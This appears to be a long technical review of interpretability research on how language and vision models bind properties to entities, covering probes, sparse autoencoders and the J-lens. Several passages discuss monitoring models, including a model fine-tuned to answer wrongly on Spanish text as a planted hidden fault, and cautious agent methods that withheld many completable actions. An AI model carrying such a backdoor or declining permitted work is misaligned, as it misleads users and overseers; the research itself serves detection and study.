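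Lu and colleagues used only 24 sentences of each type and reported the best result from many layers and combinations of positions. A probe might also succeed by detecting verbs such as "promise" rather than a representation of who leaves. To check this, they tested the probes on verbs absent from the training data. The probe for the 14-billion-parameter model still worked, but the success of the six smaller models' probes on these sentences depended heavily on the particular verbs.

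The steering result was the opposite of the one in *Legible Failures*. Pushing an instruction-tuned model's activations along the probe's direction didn't change its answers, but patching a layer about ten layers later raised accuracy on the "promised" type by 37 percentage points. The probe's direction predicted the right answer, but the model's answer didn't depend on that direction at the probed layer. This isn't surprising if the direction mostly encoded the verb, as the tests on smaller models suggest it might.

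Other evidence on how clearly models represent roles is mixed. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentence representations in four language models. Sentences with similar grammar had similar representations, whether or not the same person was acting in both. The models' hidden units showed little sign of roles, but some attention heads tracked them reliably. A probe that reads only a sentence's vector could therefore miss a role that the model represents in its attention patterns. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), by contrast, reports that a probe identifies which of two things causes the other more accurately than the model's yes-or-no answers do.

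### The right tool and the wrong target

A wrong pairing can do more harm when a model acts on it. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested models that can use software tools, called agents, on office tasks such as sending an email or moving a meeting. An agent asked to "email Alex about the launch" might correctly choose the email tool but write to the wrong Alex.

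The experiment used 60 tasks, five models (including Claude Opus and Llama 3.3 70B) and six methods for choosing an action. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong person, file or other target in 24% to 26% of runs.

The errors were far from evenly spread. The published rates imply the following counts for the simplest method, in which the agent saw the request and records and acted at once:

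| Kind of request | Tasks | Runs | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target depends on a date or on which event the user means | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| The records don't determine a single target | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Several people share a name, or a name appears in several systems | 13 | 65 | 13 |
| All others, including unambiguous requests and similar documents or accounts | 34 | 170 | 0 |

The 25 errors in the second row aren't misbindings. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old launch plan" and there are several, the agent can represent every document correctly and still have no way to know which one the user means. Suresh Babu and Indukuri counted any action on these requests as an error, and the method didn't allow the agent to ask, so it had no way to succeed.

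The 40 errors in the first row are harder to classify. The agents typically moved an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event that the user meant. This could be misbinding, if they gave one event's details to the other. But all five models failed on all eight tasks, which would be surprising if they were mixing up details at random. More likely, they all interpreted the requests in the same way, which differed from what the researchers intended.

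That leaves the 13 errors with shared names, about 4% of all runs with this method. Even these could be mistakes about what a name refers to rather than misbindings. An agent might know that one Alex works on the launch and the other in customer support, then choose the wrong one because it didn't consider which was relevant. It would be misbinding if the agent chose the Alex in customer support because it had attached the launch to him.

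The two remaining methods let the agent ask for clarification or decline to act when the target was uncertain. They eliminated wrong targets, but the agents also held back on many requests they could have completed correctly. The simplest method completed 222 of its 300 runs correctly, while the stricter cautious method completed only 78, avoiding 78 wrong actions but giving up 144 correct ones. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that neither cautious method asked for unnecessary clarification, but they counted only unambiguous requests.

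When an agent emails the wrong Alex, the remedy depends on whether it misbound a fact or misunderstood the request. If the request was ambiguous, the agent should ask the user what they meant, while a misbinding might require restating the facts or correcting the model's activations. Researchers could separate the two by using requests with only one possible target and asking the agent to list each candidate's details before it acts. If it gives one Alex's job to the other, it has misbound the facts. If it lists everything correctly and still writes to the wrong Alex, it either misinterpreted the request or made a mistake in choosing the target.

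## Probes that try to read which entity has a property

A probe for red gives one answer for each vector. If the vector summarises a whole image, a "yes" means only that something in the image is red, so even a perfectly accurate probe wouldn't show which shape is red.

Researchers have tried three ways around this problem. They read the property at the entity's own position, train a probe on whole pairings such as "red square", or use separate probes for entities and properties and then measure which entities the model has bound to which properties.

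### Reading a property where the entity is

An ordinary probe may be enough if the model stores each property in the vector for its entity. If the probe finds red at a patch showing the square, we can then attribute red to the square. But a vector can also hold facts about other entities, such as the previous character's traits, as Bogdan and Lindsey found.

A model may also answer correctly without storing the property at the entity. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compares circuits that pair things by their position in a list with circuits that pair them by content. In the position-based circuits, probes at the entity recovered its position well but its attribute poorly. The attribute was much easier to decode there in the content-based circuits. Among Qwen models, it was also much easier to decode in the versions trained with images than in the text-only versions. A probe's failure at the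 entity is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the pairing, because the model may look up the attribute only when a question requires it.

High accuracy can also be misleading if most of the right answers are "no". *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* uses probes to locate each of 100 objects in texts where a box holds at most three. For any one box, a probe that always output "not present" would be right about at least 97 of the 100 objects. The paper therefore also reports accuracy on only the objects that the text mentions.

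### Measuring pairings in bits

Huang and colleagues trained probes on whole pairings and measured the result in bits. Their measure starts from the entropy of the object code, *H*(*O*), which is the uncertainty about which objects are present before anyone looks at the model. If *N* object codes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂*N* bits. *H*(*O*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the model's representation, *Z*. The binding information is the difference:

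*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*Z*)

Suppose the only possible scenes are a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle, and they are equally likely. *H*(*O*) is then 1 bit. An additive code gives both scenes the same vector, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the binding information is 0. A code that always distinguishes the scenes has 1 bit of binding information.

Nobody can calculate *H*(*O*|*Z*) exactly for a real network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it from a probe's average loss, where the loss is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct scene. A probe that always gave the correct scene a probability of 90% would have a loss of 0.15 bits, so it would recover 0.85 bits. The average loss can't be lower than the true uncertainty, so *Z* contains at least as much information about *O* as the probe recovers.

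Some of this information needs no pairing. If a vector shows that nothing in the scene is green, it rules out every green object. A second measure therefore subtracts the information about which features are present:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*)

The main experiment used DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. Each image contained 18 different coloured shapes, drawn from six of eight colours and six of eight shapes. The test images had 131 possible sets of colours and shapes, which gives 7.0 bits of uncertainty about features. Each set allows about eight billion choices of the 18 objects, which adds 32.9 bits, for a total of 39.9 bits.

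| What the probe reads | Probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 0.3 bits |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 12.5 bits |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 bits | 13.9 bits |
| All patches | Attention | 36.8 bits | 31.0 bits |

The deep network recovered less than half of the 39.9 bits from the summary token. A quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of numbers in the vector, did nearly as well with far fewer parameters. Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe whose weights for "red square" combined a part shared by all red objects with a part shared by all squares. It recovered only 2.4 bits less than the unrestricted version. Much of the summary token's binding information therefore seems to come from multiplying colour by shape in a regular way, as in Smolensky's scheme.

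The linear probe's score of 0.3 bits probably understates how much binding information it found. Huang and colleagues subtracted the 5.4 bits of feature information that a quadratic probe recovered. Subtracting the 2.6 bits that a linear feature probe recovered would have left 3.1. A probe's score also falls if it fails to learn the regularities of the dataset. A probe that ignored the image and gave every object its average 28% chance of being present would have a loss of about 55 bits and score −15.

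Each probe also received the true answers for the objects earlier in the list. This is a valid way to calculate the total, because the presence of one object changes the odds of others, but someone monitoring a model wouldn't have those answers. Without them, the quadratic probe recovered 12.6 bits instead of 17.9.

The attention probe could give some patches more weight than others. When an object was present, the highest weight almost always fell on a patch showing that object, where the probe could read the colour and shape together. This recovers pairings well but doesn't show that the model had bound them. The image's pixels already contain all 39.9 bits, and Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can add to what the image contains. A high score on the patches therefore means that the model has kept the information, but the probe may have combined the colours and shapes itself. The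 summary token is a harder test because the model had to fit the pairings into one vector.

Huang and colleagues also tested vectors that combined the summary token with the average of the patches. In computer-generated scenes, DINOv2-Large captured 45.0% of the binding information beyond features, rising to 58.7% as a higher camera angle reduced the overlap between objects. On coloured shapes, raising the image resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased CLIP's share from 47.7% to 56.4%. On natural photographs, the models captured between 40% and 47%.

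### Why CLIP can hold a pairing and still match the wrong caption

CLIP often fails to distinguish captions with swapped words. To test whether this is because its vectors only list features, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) probed the image and caption vectors separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They trained one linear probe for each kind of object, so the probe for cubes predicted the cube's colour from the vector for a scene with two objects. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions. But CLIP itself chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time.

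Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours. A fairer baseline is 50%, because a probe that could detect only which two colours were present would be right half the time by guessing between them. The team also trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without associating them with objects. Probes on these encoders still scored 66% for images and 85% for text, so a network can retain a good deal of pairing information that its training did not require.

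Untrained networks can also retain some binding information. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that probes could identify 71% of objects from the image vectors of a randomly initialised network and 60% from its text vectors. For CLIP, the figures were 96% and 100%. Training clearly helps, but it doesn't account for all of CLIP's advantage over guessing.

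Uselis and colleagues then asked how CLIP stores the pairings. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red square, by averaging CLIP's vectors over many scenes that contained it. The sum of two such vectors approximated the vector for a scene with both objects well, explaining 84% of the variance in image vectors and 92% in text vectors after allowing for each object's place in the scene. In computer-generated scenes, subtracting one object's vector from a scene's vector and adding another's gave nearly the same result as CLIP's vector for a scene with the new object.

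A sum of objects can preserve pairings that a sum of features loses, provided that the vector for a red square contains something more than red + square. In CLIP, the extra part is small. Adding up only colours and shapes already explained 71% of the variance in image vectors and 84% in text vectors. In simplified form:

red square, blue circle ≈ red + blue + square + circle + *p*(red square) + *p*(blue circle)

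blue square, red circle ≈ red + blue + square + circle + *p*(blue square) + *p*(red circle)

Each *p* is the part specific to one combination, and a probe trained on image vectors can learn to recognise it. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the colour and shape components, newly trained probes could still identify 85% of objects from images and 99% from text, but could hardly recognise the colours and shapes themselves.

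CLIP matches images to captions by the similarity of their vectors, and both captions share the large part, red + blue + square + circle. CLIP can pick the right caption only if the specific parts of its image and caption vectors correspond. If the image and text encoders learned unrelated versions of *p* for "red square", probes would work on either kind of vector, but the matching would be close to chance.

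Uselis and colleagues argue that this happens because CLIP has no simple rule for producing the specific parts. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from the colours and shapes in a scene, then tested them on objects left out of training. Given enough training objects, probes on the predicted vectors recognised colours and shapes more than 80% of the time. They recognised whole objects much less often, and never more than 20% of the time for image vectors. If two encoders have to learn each combination separately, their vectors for a new one are unlikely to match.

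This explanation is plausible, but Koishigarina and colleagues' remedy doesn't fit it well. They improved CLIP's matching by applying a single linear transformation to its caption vectors, which suggests that the two encoders' pairings are related in a fairly regular way. The transformation might also have learned to reject implausible captions, since they trained it on captions with swapped attributes and the benchmarks used everyday scenes.

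Models that use one vector per image can avoid this failure. Uselis and colleagues trained similar models from scratch on synthetic scenes and tested them only on objects they had never seen. When there were at least 2,500 possible objects, the models began to bind new ones correctly after training on about 30% of the total. A formula that multiplied features together described the successful models well but failed to describe CLIP's pairings.

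### Which patches belong together

A researcher can also look for the model's own record of what goes together, and combine it with ordinary feature probes. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether vision models represent two patches as parts of the same object. Their best probe takes the vectors *x* and *y* of two patches and calculates

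probability of same object = *σ*(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

where *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ project the patches into a smaller space, and the probe measures how well they match there.

A linear probe can't properly tell whether two patches belong to the same car, because it gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. Suppose patches of car A score 3 and patches of car B score 1. Two patches of A then total 6, two of B total 2, and one of each totals 4. The mixed pair should have the lowest total because its patches come from different cars, but its total will always fall halfway between the other two.

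On photographs, always answering "different objects" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% with DINOv2-Large, 84.2% with a model trained on labelled images, 82.9% with CLIP and 76.3% with MAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of images. Nearby patches often belong to the same object, so a probe could beat 72.6% using distance alone. But all the models received images divided into the same patches, so distance probably can't explain why DINOv2 did so much better than MAE.

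Recognising categories doesn't fully explain the probe's success either, because it did better than a probe that first assigned each patch to a class such as "car" and then compared the classes. Li and colleagues also examined an image of a red boat and three red cars, two of them identical. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe mostly grouped patches by individual object, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. Someone who combined it with a feature probe at a late layer could therefore attribute one car's dent to another.

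Li and colleagues tested whether the model needs this information by taking the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffling it among the patches of the same image. A standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Replacing that part with the average for the correct object raised the score to 37.0%. This suggests the information is useful, although shuffling may also have disturbed other things stored in the same directions. Attention between patches was only modestly correlated with the probe's scores (0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers).

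Even a perfect same-object probe solves only part of the binding problem. It can show that a patch of red paint and a wheel belong to the same object, but it doesn't identify the property or the object.

### Propositional probes

Feng and colleagues combined all these parts for text. Each of their texts described two people by the country they live in, a food they like and their occupation. The 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations allow 4,260 propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Training a probe for each would be laborious, so they trained detectors for the 131 separate values and used the model's own tags to work out the pairings. They used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

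The probe detects values, such as "Greg" or "Peru", using one vector for each. A value's vector is the average layer-20 activation at its word in 512 simple texts built from a template, minus the average for all values of that type. At each word of a new text, the probe picks the value whose vector has the highest dot product with the activation, or none if no value passes a threshold.

**Finding the binding subspace.** In the text "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore," a model gives John and Spain different but corresponding tags, called binding IDs. Swapping tags had already shown that they affect the model's answers, but not how the tag on a name corresponds to the tag on a country. Feng and colleagues found the correspondence by removing the tags and looking for ways to restore them.

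1. Move the tags of both names to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and its chance of choosing the right country is about 50%.
2. Push John's activation in some direction *x* and Mary's in the opposite direction. Push Spain's in a direction *y* and Singapore's in the opposite direction.
3. Ask where each person lives, and call the average probability of the right answer *F*(*x*, *y*).

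Pushing only the names doesn't help, because the countries still have identical tags, and pushing only the countries fails for the same reason. The answers improve only if the two directions correspond. For small pushes,

*F*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0.5 + *x*ᵀ*Hy*

where *H* is a matrix of second derivatives, which record how the effect of each push on a name depends on each push on a country. This matrix covers every pair of directions at once, so nobody has to try them one by one. Feng and colleagues decomposed it into matching pairs of directions and kept the 50 strongest, out of 5,120 dimensions.

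**Assembling the propositions.** The method projects the layer-15 activations at two words onto these directions and calculates a score, a weighted dot product that is high if the model has bound the words together. For each country, food and occupation that the detectors find, the method picks the name with the highest score. If "nurse" scores higher with "Greg" than with "Laura", the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

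The table compares the probes with asking the model. "All correct" is the share of texts for which a method gave exactly the right six propositions. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the output and the truth, divided by the number in either.

| Text | Probes: all correct | Asking: all correct | Probes: overlap | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
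| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, with "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, with the same instruction | 24% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Feng and colleagues note that random guessing would score close to zero, but a method that found all the values and guessed who they belonged to would typically get three of the six propositions right and three wrong, for an overlap of 3/9. When they replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap on template texts was 0.33, so the real subspace adds a great deal.

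Many of the failures on the stories came from the detectors. They found the right names in 99% of stories, the right countries in 92%, the right occupations in 88% and the right foods in 85%. If these errors were independent, the detectors would get every value right in about 68% of stories, and the pairings would be completely right in about four fifths of those.

### When the probes and the answers disagree

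The last four rows of the table are the most relevant to monitoring. Telling the model to answer the opposite ruined its answers but hardly affected the probes. For the last row, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish, as an attacker might to create a hidden fault. The model then got every proposition wrong. The probes' overlap fell only from 0.78 to 0.68, although the probes recovered a complete set of propositions much less often.

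In a third test, the texts stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the probes and the model's answers were less accurate when the facts went against the stereotype, but the probes were less biased than the answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias can affect how a model binds the facts as well as how it answers questions about them. When bias affects the binding, the probe can make the same mistake as the model.

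These results are good evidence that a model can keep a correct record of a text while giving wrong answers about it. Ravulapalli and colleagues found something similar in errors that nobody had deliberately caused. But calling the record a belief goes beyond this evidence, because Feng and colleagues counted a probe as right if it agreed with the text. The probes have no way to represent that a statement is false or that a character is lying. Given "It isn't true that Greg is a nurse", they might well output WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

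The method also infers the relation from the type of word, so it reads every country as a place where someone lives. It couldn't distinguish a person who lives in Peru from one who has left. Deception is harder still, because the model and the user can each be the deceiver or the deceived. The binding score is symmetric, so it is the same whichever of "model" and "user" comes first and can't show who is deceiving whom. Feng and colleagues suggest role-filler binding as a next step, and Dawlah and colleagues test for it in a part of the activations called the J-space.

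Some word orders cause errors even with simple facts. The probes worked well when a name was far from its country, and with several sentence arrangements. But when a text introduced two friends by name, then said where "the latter" lives before saying where "the former" does, the probes got both countries right only 44% of the time. Guessing separately for each country would give 25%, and matching the names and countries in order would give 0%, so the subspace seems to contain a mixture of real pairings and list order. In most failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised accuracy to 76%, but that rule would cause errors in a text about two people who live in France.

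### Controls for a binding probe

If Greg is always the nurse in the training texts, a probe can learn to output "nurse" whenever it detects Greg. The test set should pair familiar entities and properties in new ways. Huang and colleagues kept all combinations of objects in the test images out of the training images, and Koishigarina and colleagues also separated their data by pairing. But a probe with one output per colour can't learn to label a cube red without examples of red cubes, so the new combinations in Koishigarina and colleagues' test were presumably combinations of two objects. A stricter test would exclude red cubes from the training data and use a probe that builds "red cube" from "red" and "cube".

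As with the CLIP probes, the baseline should be a guess among the properties that are present.

**Unseen entities.** A probe may learn separate facts about each name instead of a general way to read pairings. In their work on binding IDs, Li and Webb checked for this by estimating the tags from half of the entities and testing them on the other half. Feng and colleagues likewise split the names and countries between fitting and testing their binding subspace. However, their name detector can only recognise the 60 names it has averages for, so the full method wouldn't work on stories that use other names.

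**Changing only the question.** Ravulapalli and colleagues' control changes only the noun in the question, so it detects a probe whose predictions don't depend on the question. In a version with four nouns and four actions, probes on four models predicted the new noun's action 73% to 87% of the time and the original noun's action 10% to 13% of the time. Both figures would be 25% if the predictions didn't depend on the question. The equivalent test for an image of a square and a circle is to ask for the square's colour and then the circle's. Swapping the colours and asking again would also detect a probe that had learned that squares are usually red.

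Ravulapalli and Chadha describe a probe as "an external decoder, not the model's own readout". They also found that a probe kept from before further training and one refitted afterwards could give different impressions of how the model had changed. Probes can read pairings from CLIP's vectors that CLIP itself hardly uses when matching images to text. Researchers therefore also need to edit what a probe reads and check that the model's answers change to match, as Dai and colleagues did with their grid.

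The edit should also leave other entities unchanged. Feng and colleagues tested this with texts about three people. They exchanged the parts of two names' activations that lay in the binding subspace, and counted the result as a success only if those two people swapped countries and the third person's country stayed the same. The exchange worked for every pair, although they had found the subspace using texts about only two people. Yet in an example with three people, the binding score didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. The subspace contained the information the model needed to tell them apart, but the probe read it too noisily to distinguish them.

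## Feature dictionaries and vocabulary readouts

Someone has to decide what a probe should look for before training it. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes needed detectors for 131 names, countries, foods and occupations, and would miss a fact about anything else. Sparse autoencoders and the J-lens list the concepts present in a vector without anyone choosing them in advance. Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features from the activations, and the J-lens scores every word in the model's vocabulary. However, the resulting lists can leave out which properties belong to the same person or object.

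### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

A sparse autoencoder has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compares a vector *h* from the model with every feature in the dictionary and gives each one a score:

score of feature *i* = *e*ᵢ · (*h* − *b*)

Here *e*ᵢ is a vector that the autoencoder has learned for the feature, and *b* is a constant offset. In one common design, a feature is active if its score passes a threshold, and its strength, *a*ᵢ, equals that score. All other features get a strength of zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input vector from the active features' directions.

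Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original while keeping few features active. The dictionaries are large; Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, used dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For any one vector, a researcher gets a short list of active features and their strengths.

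The autoencoder is trained to rebuild vectors using few active features, and nothing in this training concerns entities. It keeps a feature that helps with this, whether the feature corresponds to "red", "red square" or "the previous thing was red".

### Reading the two scenes

Suppose a dictionary has features for red, blue, square and circle. The features it lists for our two scenes depend on where the vector comes from.

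| Source of the vector | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, added into one vector | red, blue, square, circle | red, blue, square, circle |
| Patch showing the square | red, square | blue, square |
| Patch showing the circle | blue, circle | red, circle |
| End of a text describing the square, then the circle | blue, circle, previous red, previous square | red, circle, previous blue, previous square |

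The first row is the feature code again, and no choice of features can recover pairings that the vector has lost. Real pooled vectors may contain more than a sum, as CLIP's do, but the part that preserves the pairing can be small. An autoencoder with a limited number of features might use most of them to represent the rest of the vector.

The patches give the right pairings as long as each patch contains information about only one object.

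The last row assumes that the model keeps facts about the current and previous objects in different directions, as Qwen3-32B does with characters' traits. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) consider a model that stores *x* + *Ay*, where *x* is the sum of the current object's features, *y* is the sum of the previous object's features, and the matrix *A* maps the previous object's features to new directions. If there are *m* features, the autoencoder will probably find 2*m* directions, including one for "red" on the current object and another for "red" on the previous object. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

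Echo features preserve the pairing, but only for someone who can tell them apart from the features they echo. The echo of "red" is active while the model reads about a blue circle that follows a red square, so someone who names the feature from such texts may call it "red" too. The last row of the table would then be the same list for both scenes.

Wattenberg and Viégas add that an echo can predict a model's behaviour without being the best place to change it. A probe for toxic text might detect the echo from the previous word, while the model's next word depends mostly on the original. They present this as conjecture, but Bogdan and Lindsey later found something similar in Qwen3-32B, which answered direct questions about a character using the original trait rather than the copy.

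Giving every neuron or feature a single, obvious meaning wouldn't solve the binding problem, because a feature for "red" still wouldn't show which shape was red.

### One feature for a pair, or two

An autoencoder may also learn a single feature for "red square". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains why, using the example of a red triangle and crediting Wattenberg and Viégas. Training penalises active features, and one combined feature incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. If "red" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, rebuilding red + square takes either two features with a total strength of 2 or one combined feature with a strength of about 1.41.

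This saving has nothing to do with whether the model binds colours to shapes. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each of the four possible objects, and a feature is active if its score is above 1. On a patch that shows only a red square, the scores are:

| Vector | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a red square | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
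| Sum of red square and blue circle | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Sum of blue square and red circle | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The feature list is correct for the patch. For the sums, all four features are active in both scenes, so the list includes two objects that aren't there. An active "red square" feature is therefore good evidence that one object is both red and square only if the vector distinguishes that case from one where red and square belong to different objects.

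Combined features also fail on new combinations. If the dictionary has "green square" and "red circle" but no "green circle", both features score 0.71 on a green circle. A threshold of 1 then detects neither feature, and a threshold below 0.71 detects both, even though neither object is present.

Wattenberg and Viégas point out that *m* features can form up to *m*² ordered pairs, so a dictionary that included every combination could need far more entries. Pairs of 128 concepts would fill all 16,384 entries in the smaller of Sun and colleagues' dictionaries. An autoencoder also needs much more training data to find rare pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for it to find, while "inspiring architecture" is not. Likewise, "the model deceives the user" would have to be common enough in the training data to get its own feature, separate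 from the one for "the user deceives the model."

Real dictionaries contain many combined features. Wattenberg and Viégas cite an early one from Anthropic, in which Bricken and colleagues (2023) found separate features for prepositions in scientific text and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) tested this more systematically by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The first autoencoder's features often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary.

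A combined feature can also switch off a general one, an effect called absorption. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a feature for numerical quantities stops responding to dates and percentages once they have their own features. Similarly, a "red square" feature could leave "red" inactive when a red square is present, so someone searching for red things would miss the square.

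Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Tree SAE* by arranging features in a tree, where a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. "Red square" could then appear in the list together with "red". But each feature has only one parent, so "red square" can belong under "red" or "square", not both. Cao and colleagues also show that unrelated features can be active together. In one dictionary, a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was active only when a feature for times of day and weekdays was weakly active, so by the usual test the political feature counted as a special case of the time feature.

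### Adding a word can remove features

If features combined simply, the features active for "yellow shovel" would be those for "shovel" plus a few for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each, using models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They placed the phrases in the sentence "This is a …" and compared the features active at the noun with and without adjectives.

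The adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's original features, and more adjectives switched off more of them. Autoencoders can avoid this fault. When Bolik and colleagues generated artificial vectors by adding known features together, sufficiently large dictionaries gave almost exactly the combined list of features.

Absorption could explain some of the losses, but the pattern was similar in dictionaries designed to reduce it. Many of the missing features had been active in earlier layers, up to about 60% of them in the middle layers of the smallest model. At the noun, most of those features had scores close to zero, not strongly negative, which suggests they had faded without the model actively suppressing them.

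Each phrase described only one object, so the experiment doesn't show whether dictionaries preserve pairings. It does show that comparing two scenes by their lists of active features is risky, because a feature for the square may be active for only one scene even when both contain the square, if the adjective differs.

### Do dictionaries learn roles or order?

Direct tests of whether autoencoders learn features for roles or bindings are hard to find. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* comes closest. It compares features in sentence vectors with pairs such as "the subject is *actor*" and "the verb is *see*". For each pair, it measures how likely a feature is to be more active on a sentence that contains the pair than on one that doesn't. Ordinary autoencoders did worse than those trained with labels for the pairs, as expected, because ordinary training doesn't single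 out those pairs.

Even a perfect "subject is *actor*" feature wouldn't show who did what. In "The actor was seen by the lawyer", the actor is the grammatical subject, but the lawyer is the one who saw. A monitor would need features for who performs the action and who receives it, and these would have to respond the same way in active and passive sentences.

Sun and colleagues found features that may relate to binding in a different way. Most features are rarely active, but some are active on more than 10% of tokens. A group of these had no fixed meaning and came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

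To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model along each direction and asked another language model which feature the continuation matched. This judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The features therefore seem to mark whichever topic is current, much as a tag could mark an entity. Sun and colleagues say this doesn't prove a binding mechanism, and a topic isn't an entity. If a model does use such features for people, researchers couldn't permanently label one "Greg", because it would stand for someone else in the next text.

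Binding IDs present a similar difficulty. Wattenberg and Viégas warned that a model could give entities almost random tags, as long as the tags in one text were far enough apart. An autoencoder would then find no recurring pattern to learn. Later research found that tags largely follow list order, and "second in the list" does recur from text to text, so a dictionary could plausibly have a feature for it. A researcher would still have to match the features active at "Ann" with those active at "pie", since neither set contains the pairing by itself.

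### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a readout that needs no dictionary training. It estimates how much an activation pushes the model toward producing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later in its output.

The first step is to measure how a tiny change in a vector at one layer affects the model's final vectors. For layer *ℓ*, Gurnee and colleagues compute

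*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

where *t* is the position of the change and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. Each entry in this matrix describes how one number in the final vector responds to one number at layer *ℓ*. They average over positions and a thousand texts, so the result reflects the model's general tendencies and not what it is about to say in one particular context.

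The second step turns an activation into scores for words:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ*h*))

*W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and "norm" rescales the vector as the model does before that step. Researchers usually read only the highest-scoring tokens.

The J-lens can reveal concepts that the model never writes. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the copied sentence, the J-lens gave "nine" at one layer and "seven" at later ones.

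Each word has a J-lens vector, and moving an activation in that vector's direction raises the word's score. The J-space is the set of all sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the sum closest to it. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, this component accounted for less than 10% of the activation's variance but strongly affected what the model reported. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and replaced part of its activation with the corresponding part for another item. Replacing the J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the activation.

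Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens treats concepts as a flat collection. If its top words are "spider", "legs" and "eight", the lens doesn't show how they are related. This affects even single concepts whose names take more than one token. "Prompt injection", a hidden instruction meant to hijack a model, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to work out that they belong together.

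The complete set of scores could still preserve almost everything in the activation, because a model has more words in its vocabulary than numbers in its vectors. But a reader sees only the top-scoring words, and these could easily be the same for the two deception sentences.

### Testing the J-space for roles

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the J-space contains roles that a reader of the top words would miss. They used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the last of which is the only one trained to follow instructions. Each group of four sentences varied who acted and who came first. After each sentence, they asked the model who had acted. In one group, the question was "Who treated someone?":

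| Sentence | Score for "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

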